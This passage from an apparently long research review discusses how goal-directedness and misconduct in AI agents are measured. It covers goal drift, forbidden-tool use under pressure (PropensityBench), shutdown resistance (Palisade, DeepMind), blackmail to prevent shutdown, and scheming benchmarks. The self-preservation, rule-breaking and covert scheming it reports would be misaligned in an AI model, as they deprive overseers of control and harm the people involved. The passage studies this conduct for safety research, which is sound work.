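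They also enlarged the target area from a single square to as many as four squares on each side. The agents still behaved optimally, but their scores fell because more ways of behaving now did well, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. The score is best understood as an amount of evidence, and longer tasks offer more of it, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

One advantage of this measure over comparing a task with its parts is that an evaluator doesn't have to know the goal in advance. The evaluator can search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts behaviour, so the measure might help find goals that nobody assigned. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing users' preferences, without knowing in which direction.

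But the evaluator must still choose which features of the world the goals may concern. If the true goal concerns other features, the score may be misleadingly low. If the goals may concern the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. The calculation also requires running alternative policies in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues did this only in the cliff world.

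### The missing cheese and the grain of a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese from the example, which makes every route equally good. A mouse that wanders at random is then indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese, so they argue that the definition is too permissive. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

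Both points are correct. If the score measures evidence, it should be zero, because behavior in an empty maze is not evidence about an appetite for cheese. But a model with a goal nobody assigned it would also score zero in any test that gave it no chance to pursue that goal.

In another variant, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how one formalises the choice, but the definition seems to make the score zero again. If only ending up in the black hole counts, both directions have the same value, so every imaginary seeker chooses at random.

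Their objection about how specifically to define a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger. This problem arose in the cliff world when the target area covered several squares. The optimal agent went to the nearest ones, so a goal limited to those squares predicted its moves better than the goal it was built to pursue.

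Experiments can rule out some of the candidate goals. Swapping the cheese for a yellow sponge can distinguish two of them, and moving the agent to the far side of the target area can distinguish the narrow goal from the broad one. Tests will never cover every finer distinction, but an evaluator needs to test only those that would matter in use.

A more practical problem arises when two mice compete for the cheese. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively because each measure reflects how well a particular formal model fits a system. But they accept that such measures may be useful if evaluators state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

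### Goal drift under pressure

In the mouse example, the goal stays the same throughout, but a model can gradually depart from its assigned goal over a long run, which is called *goal drift*. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by making a model the portfolio manager of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt gave the model one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each stock served only one of these goals, so the model couldn't pursue both.

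The main score subtracts a model's result in a run with pressure to drift from its result in a run without it. If a model puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. This removes some differences in ability, because a model that is bad at picking stocks will be bad in both runs.

The pressure came from news articles and emails, such as a complaint from a pension fund about poor returns. None contained an instruction to change the goal. With a system prompt that merely stated the goal, drift over 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make money. With the money-making goal, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions greatly reduced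 the drift.

The high scores probably don't reflect poor ability, because the stronger models had them and a few extra words nearly removed them. Messages that appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm worked better than blunt demands, so in some of the drift the models seem to be pursuing goals they learned in training. Some of it may also be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since few human fund managers would take "maximise profit" to mean that nothing else matters.

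In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 quarters as a step towards its real goal, cutting emissions. It then had to notice that the fund had reached a set size and switch to that goal. Arike and colleagues scored two kinds of drift: buying the wrong stocks after the switch, and failing to sell the ones already held. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 such runs. In the hardest version, though, with 64 quarters before the switch and pressure afterwards, it scored 0.72 for failing to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure. When asked for its goal at the end, it usually gave one that differed from the system prompt, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini had therefore lost the goal itself, rather than just pursuing it badly.

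#### Why long runs cause drift

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. This mostly produced much less drift, so length alone didn't explain the result. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that models were continuing the pattern of their previous behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

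The most useful test for separating ability from tendency kept the portfolio but deleted the record of how the agent had built it. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the profit phase. The models could handle a large portfolio, so its complexity had not stopped them from switching. Sinha and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic, where a record full of wrong totals made further mistakes more likely.

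### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure and with a strong prompt, none of them drifted over 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued the drift, and some made it worse. Reasoning models resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the inherited run also included 32 quarters of pursuing a different goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

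Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the models to use the whole budget, including stocks they held, and because the same models had recovered fully in other settings. Those recoveries show that the models could sell stocks, but not that they could work out, after a long and misleading record, that selling was the next step.

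Misunderstanding the prompt can be mistaken for drift. When the prompt didn't say that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini often failed to return fully to its goal, but it consistently succeeded once a sentence saying so was added. The other models changed little, so the unclear instruction explains only part of the result.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency department, where the assigned goal was to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones. The pressure to drift came from messages and from patient deaths, as critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most newer models kept to the goal, and fewer of them inherited drift than in the trading simulation. An agent that began treating the sickest patients first would have counted as drifting, so a low drift score means that an agent is faithful to its instructions, whether or not that is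 desirable.

#### Drift in one direction

Reversing the goal is a better way to rule out poor ability. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave programming agents 12 tasks in a small code base, along with a standing instruction. The instruction was either to anonymise user records or, under an authorised agreement, to send them without anonymising them. The two versions differed in a single setting, so neither instruction was harder to follow. Comments in the code contained arguments against whichever instruction the agent had.

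Without such comments, GPT-5 mini almost never broke either instruction. With them, it broke the instruction not to anonymise nearly every time, but hardly ever broke the instruction to anonymise. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted mainly towards privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it. Both directions take the same edit, so inability can't explain why a model fails in only one. Either the models favour one value over the other, or the comments on one side were more persuasive.

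In another pair of tasks, the agents had to write passwords directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to do so, even without comments opposing it. A second model, which looked only for deliberate violations, found none to match these failures, so Saebo and colleagues suggest that they may have been failures of ability. The two methods agreed on a third pair, about speed and security. By the ninth task of every run, GPT-5 mini was openly breaking an instruction to skip a security check.

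### Reading a map and a plan from inside a model

An evaluator who sees only an agent's actions may fault it for a choice that made sense given its beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to recover those beliefs from the internal activity of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to reach a marked goal on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls.

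The researchers first checked whether each of the model's moves lay on a shortest path. In the smallest grids 97.3% of moves did, compared with 78.7% in the largest. All moves did in grids without walls, but only 66.6% did in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's choices seem to depend on the layout of the task and not on, say, a habit of moving right.

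Some grids contained a key. Where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs. In a third layout, two paths were equally short and a key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

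The researchers suggest that training taught the model to associate keys with progress, as in many games. If so, the detours are a small case of an unassigned goal interfering with an assigned one. But the prompt explained what keys were for, so the model may sometimes have misjudged whether it needed one. The third layout is weaker evidence of interference, because taking the path with the key had no disadvantage.

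#### What the probes recovered

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Here the probe classified each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, and it was right for about 70% of squares. It nearly always marked the goal's true square as the goal, but it usually marked several neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its top prediction for the position of the goal or the agent was on average less than two squares from the true position, even in the largest grids.

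On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on this blurred map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is the right kind of test, but its result is not decisive. If the model acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the true map does. It predicted them slightly worse, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the true one. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred position to one square. Allowing several candidate squares raised the figure above that for the true map, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

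A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But real paths often continue in a straight line, so a probe that had learned only that pattern would also beat random guessing.

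Reasoning made the next move easier to read but made the map and the longer plans harder to read. One interpretation is that the model works with the whole map first and then focuses on the immediate step.

#### What decoding a plan proves

A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains information about moves it has yet to make, but not that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing one layer at the positions they had probed had no effect, even though a probe could read the map from a single layer there. The researchers leave open whether the information they probed causes the model's moves.

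A plan can cause a system's moves even if the system isn't pursuing a goal. The pins on a music box's cylinder determine the coming notes, and anyone who knows the mechanism can predict those notes by reading the pins. Evidence that a system is pursuing a goal would be that its plan changes when the goal changes, and that it forms a new plan when something blocks the old one.

The evidence from decoding the goal's location has a similar limitation. The prompt included that location, so any system that processed the text properly might represent it. A useful comparison would tell the model to avoid that square. If the probe found the square just as easily, it would be detecting what the model had read rather than what it was trying to reach.

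Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and a classifier that examined the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. They argue that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. However, their test compared the fixed weights of separate networks, while the grid study examined one model's activity during a task. Their result shows that a probe may not transfer between systems, which is a weaker claim than that probes can't find goals.

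### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would presumably go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to study failures without looking inside the model. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error.

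Suppose the correct arrival time for a journey is 22:00. An agent that answers 20:00 every time has a bias of two hours and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. An agent that answers 20:00 half the time and midnight the other half is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. An agent that alternates between 20:00 and 22:00 has a bias of one hour, and its squared bias equals its variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

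Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. This isn't only because harder questions take longer, since the pattern also appeared among repeated answers to the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, because a longer argument can make more of the wrong options seem plausible.

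Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second effect was less clear. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

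Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They note that their tasks had clear right answers, so the results don't cover systems that learn a badly specified goal in training. In those systems, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that consistent error can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. For example, the agent that always answers 20:00 has forgotten the two-hour time difference, so we can't tell from its consistency what it is trying to do. The measure therefore separates ability from tendency no better than the prediction score does.

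The critique also points out that error-incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent", even though it made hardly any errors. In a reply, the paper's side accepted that the word had caused confusion and that some of the conclusions about alignment were overstated, and proposed the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the general approach. He argued that measured trends are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments, and that having a model with so little bias would put us in a much better position.

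How reassuring low bias is depends on what the evaluator measures. Suppose an agent always books the airline that its training happened to reward, but picks a different flight each time. An evaluator who measured only arrival times would find mostly inconsistent error and miss the steady preference for one airline. MacDermott and colleagues face the same problem when they choose which features of the world a goal can be about.

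The measure also compares separate runs, so it can miss steady pursuit of a goal within a single run. An agent that settled on a different wrong goal in each run, and followed it faithfully to the end, would count as highly inconsistent. The drift experiments measure this steadiness more directly because they follow an agent's choices through one long run.

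## Experiments where the assigned goal conflicts with a rule

An agent that steadily pursues its assigned goal is usually doing what the user wants. This becomes a problem when the goal conflicts with a rule, as it did for the agent that entered a false date of birth to get a fare under 400 euros. An honest agent would have been just as able to enter the false date. The dishonest one either pursued the booking harder or gave the rule less weight.

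To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to hold ability constant, for instance by testing the same model twice, and change only how strongly the model pursues its goal. If harmful conduct rises when the model pursues its goal more strongly, goal-directedness is contributing to the harm. Several recent experiments come close to this design, but most also change how clear the rule is or what the goal requires.

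### A permitted tool that fails and a forbidden one that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) places models in simulated workplaces in four fields: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (AI systems copying themselves or gathering resources without permission). It runs each of its 979 scenarios under six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. All the tools are simulated, so a model can choose a harmful action that it couldn't carry out in reality.

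Each scenario gives the agent a task and two tools, either of which would complete it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and describe the harm it would do. The forbidden tool works, but the permitted one fails every time, with an error message indicating a fault in the system behind the tool rather than in the agent's request.

After the opening instructions, the agent receives up to twelve messages, each more pressing than the last. Depending on the run, they concern deadlines, money, shrinking computing resources, plans to replace the agent, offers of more authority, or signs that nobody is checking its work. Early messages come from automated systems and later ones from executives or board members. A model's score is the share of runs in which it uses the forbidden tool at least once.

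| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
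| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these scores. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they could use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time. Their most common justification was that the action was necessary to complete the task, which suggests that the goal led them to break the rule. This is only modest evidence about the cause, because another model sorted the justifications and a stated reason may not be the real one.

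The last column shows the scores when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name. In one scenario, a name that described a forced escalation of privileges became one that sounded like an ordinary logging option. The tool's function, the warning about its consequences, the goal, the pressure and the model's abilities all stayed the same, yet o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4's nearly quadrupled. Harmful conduct can therefore rise a great deal without any increase in goal-directedness, because a model is less likely to follow a rule when the forbidden action doesn't sound dangerous.

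### Why persistence counts against a model

Only the forbidden tool can complete the task, so an agent determined to finish it will score badly, even if it would have used the safe tool had that worked. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score of 0%, so the score can't distinguish obeying the rule from not trying.

An agent also can't end the run by giving up. If it says it can't complete the task safely, it receives the next, more pressing message. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels, more often than any other model, and still used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of runs. An employee who reports that a job can't be done properly would normally expect help or a different task, not a dozen increasingly urgent demands to do it. Some of GPT-4o's failures would presumably not have happened if its first refusal had ended the run.

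The rise from no pressure to full pressure is also hard to interpret, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to break the rule. Without pressure, GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of runs. If it had the same chance at each of the thirteen levels (the opening and twelve messages), and pressure made no difference, it would use the tool in

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ = 46.5%

of full runs, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation predicts 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 77.8%, so repetition alone probably can't explain that model's rise. For o3 it predicts 25%, well above the actual 10.5%. The calculation treats the levels as independent, which they aren't, since a model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again. A run of the same length with neutral messages would settle how much the pressure itself contributes.

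More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a new message, which suggests that the messages influenced its behavior. But a neutral request to continue might have had some of the same effect.

Ability isn't perfectly constant either. An agent often has to gather several pieces of information before it can use the permitted tool, whereas the forbidden tool needs none. A weak model may use the forbidden tool because it is easier. This could partly explain why Qwen 3 8B, a small model, used the forbidden tool in 57.8% of runs without any pressure.

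A fairer test of persistence would let the permitted tool succeed on, say, the sixth attempt, so that an agent that kept trying would finish the task safely. Many of these agents wouldn't have made six attempts. In the runs where they broke the rule, they had first tried the permitted tool an average of only 2.9 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.5. That looks more like taking a short cut than exhausting the safe options, although the error messages gave them little reason to expect that another try would help.

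### Threats to the agent and to its goal

In PropensityBench, breaking the rule lets the agent complete its task. Other experiments test for misconduct that protects the agent or keeps its goal from being changed.

The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 work on "agentic misalignment". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one experiment in which Claude 4 learned from a company's fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

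Anthropic's work identified two kinds of pressure that can lead to such conduct: a threat to the agent, such as shutdown, and a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's. But it used only three scenarios. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes those scenarios as contrived and objects that they added urgency on top of the threat. It uses 35 calmer scenarios, set in seven industries. In these, an agent with two or three easy office tasks comes across a threat while reading its messages and, separately, an opportunity to do something improper about it. Nothing in the scenario sets a deadline or points out the connection between the threat and the opportunity.

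The scenarios use five kinds of threat. The agent may learn that someone plans to shut it down, that a new directive conflicts with its original purpose, that it won't get an upgrade, that it will lose a tool, or that it will lose access to data or computing power. Zhang and colleagues ran each scenario 25 times per model, then removed the threat, the opportunity or both.

| Share of runs with misconduct | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only | Neither |
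|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 20.2% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
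| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With the same model and opportunity, adding the threat raises average misconduct across the ten models from 17% to 24% (first two columns). Most of that increase comes from the two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. The threat makes no difference or slightly reduces misconduct in the two smallest GPT models, which seem to take an improper opportunity with or without a threat.

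Threats to the agent's existence and to its goal tended to produce more misconduct than the other three kinds of threat. Zhang and colleagues are rightly cautious about this comparison. Each kind of threat appears in only seven scenarios, and those scenarios also differ in what the agent could do about the threat, so a more tempting opportunity for misconduct could explain the difference.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about how hard the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks. The tasks were trivial, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents completed them. Misconduct that keeps an agent running might serve its assigned task or an unassigned goal, and the rates don't distinguish between the two.

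Some of the misconduct may not reflect a goal. A second model checked whether each agent's written reasoning identified the threat, identified the opportunity, recognised that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and explained the decision. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs, but only 30% of its responses did all four. Zhang and colleagues treat misconduct with full awareness as a failure of values. They treat misconduct with partial awareness as a possible sign of a gap in ability, or of written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model decided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved, although 99.8% of its responses showed full awareness.

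### Shutdown before the task is finished

The safety organisation Palisade Research ran an experiment in 2025 that put an assigned task in conflict with shutdown. A model worked through a list of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it was told that its next request would trigger a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable of the 13 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

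Nobody had told those models to allow the shutdown. Adding an instruction to allow it reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was 67%. It fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates the cause through a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each version of the experiment ran 1,000 times.

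| Version | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but someone will also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the versions where the shutdown interrupted the task, Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including saving the answers so far or submitting them early. The 7% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful resistance.

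The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 runs of each version. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for that exact wording. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test, they worked less well than the instructions Google DeepMind had written. Arike and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity to wording in their trading simulation, where a few extra words about the goal greatly reduced drift.

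Google DeepMind concludes that the instructions were ambiguous, and that the model resisted shutdown because it treated the maths as its main task. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and 89% of those with one, the reasoning also raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real challenge. If the model suspected a puzzle, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in a real task.

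The last row of the table best separates goals from ability. The model and its original instructions are the same, but the model has already finished its work, and it no longer resists shutdown. A drive to survive should have caused as much resistance after the task was finished as before. The resistance therefore seems to come from pursuing an unfinished assigned task, at least when the instructions leave unclear whether the task or the shutdown takes priority.

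In the comments, a critic argues that "ambiguity" is the wrong name for this, because the model worked out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal and acted on that reasoning, which is what worries people who write about power-seeking. The critic adds that a clear instruction outweighed the reasoning but didn't remove it, and that nobody can write an instruction in advance for every harmful action that might help with a task. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a model could resist shutdown because it would stop the current task, or because training has given the model a general, lasting tendency to preserve itself. The team member thinks the first, narrower explanation fully accounts for the results.

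The two largely agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about how much the narrow case matters, because the critic expects the same reasoning to spread to more situations as companies train models on longer tasks. The experiment can't settle that, but it clearly shows that goal-directedness towards a harmless assigned goal can lead a model to act in ways its users wouldn't want.

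Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer from Palisade's results that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. No model was causing serious harm by continuing, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. Thorstad also argues that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so even if survival is useful for one goal, the system may not seek survival overall. These are good reasons to doubt the conclusion about future systems, but they don't count against the narrower finding that an unfinished task can make a model resist an interruption.

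### Adding a long-term goal

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studies *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent an ordinary short task that it can complete honestly. Some runs also give the agent an explicit long-term goal, such as protecting its own position or gaining influence, while everything else stays the same.

Depending on the model, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs without the long-term goal and in 74% to 81% with it. The same models had the same tools in both conditions, so a difference in ability can't explain the increase.

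Part of the increase comes from how the researchers chose the scenarios. They ran each candidate scenario with a long-term goal and a light hint about pursuing it, and kept the scenario only if at least one model schemed. This selection raises all the rates, so they aren't estimates of how often agents scheme in ordinary use. It also exaggerates the effect of the goal, because it removes scenarios where the goal made no difference.

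The long-term goals were designed to conflict with the user's short task. In one scenario, an AI auditor at a bank had the stated goal of making sure that the bank would continue to depend on it. An agent that pursues such a goal is following part of its instructions, so the experiment shows that models will often pursue a bad goal that someone has assigned to them, at the expense of the user's task. That is a real danger for anyone who uses an agent that someone else has set up. In the shutdown experiments, by contrast, the assigned goal was harmless and the danger came from how the model pursued it.

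*Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) had already separated an agent's propensity to scheme from its capability to do so. Zhang and colleagues class the study's scenarios as realistic, unlike Anthropic's. Ruan and colleagues object that the study used only a few scenarios and varied factors too broad to show exactly what causes scheming.

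### Whether more capable models behave worse

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models' capability and their propensity for harmful conduct are "largely decoupled", which is a reason to measure propensity separately. They compared their twelve models' scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of about 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper describes this in one place as a link between capability and safety and in another as a link between capability and propensity, so it is unclear whether the more capable models behaved slightly better or slightly worse. In either case, the correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation between models.

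But twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a fairly strong link in either direction is still possible. Popularity with chat users is also a poor measure of planning competence. The individual scores are more persuasive than the correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 79.0% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.2%, though both had high ratings.

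Within a family of models, the more capable ones mostly misbehave less. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the misconduct rate is 18.5% for GPT-5.4 nano, 14.3% for GPT-5.4 mini, 12.5% for GPT-5.4 and 4.2% for the newer GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 7.0% in version 4.5 to 0.2% in version 4.6. These results show that a company can increase a model's ability without increasing this kind of misconduct. They aren't evidence that ability itself makes models behave better, because developers may also have improved their safety training.

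Palisade's results seem to show the opposite, because the most capable models resisted shutdown most. But the test counted a model as resisting only if it succeeded in answering further questions, so a weaker model that tried to avoid shutdown and failed would have looked obedient. The pattern may therefore reflect models' ability to resist as well as their inclination to do so.

### The effect of training for reasoning

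Companies train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for outcomes and so might teach it to pursue them more single-mindedly. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training makes models more likely to pursue *instrumental goals*, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, which help with almost any other goal. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about avoiding shutdown, breaking into computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception.

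Comparing finished models is a poor way to answer that question, because they differ in much more than their training for reasoning. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored far below the non-reasoning GPT-4o, while Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model learned first by imitating worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Its developers released copies from many stages of this process, and Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of them the same 76 tasks. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response showed instrumental behaviour.

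| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. By the end of training, the rate was less than half the rate after the first stage. Of the 76 tasks, 13 had stopped producing instrumental responses and only 3 had started to. The rate for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although Alparslan and colleagues tested it only at the beginning and end of this process.

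They suggest that rewards for correct answers in maths and code don't directly encourage a model to gather resources or avoid oversight, and may narrow its behaviour to the kinds of reasoning that earn rewards. The fall could also be partly an artefact of the test, which cut off every response after 1,024 tokens. Reasoning training often makes models write longer responses. If the later copies were still reasoning at the cutoff, the judge would have had less of a plan to flag.

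A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average but on only 55% at step 200, so the height of the peak is uncertain. The judges agreed on 88% of the final model's responses, so the low rate at the end is more reliable.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used the same 76 tasks to compare Qwen3 models with and without training for long reasoning. A short addition to each prompt either urged the model to prioritize completing its objective and preserve its ability to act, or forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar conduct.

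| Model | Prompt urges completion | Prompt forbids such conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, ordinary | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

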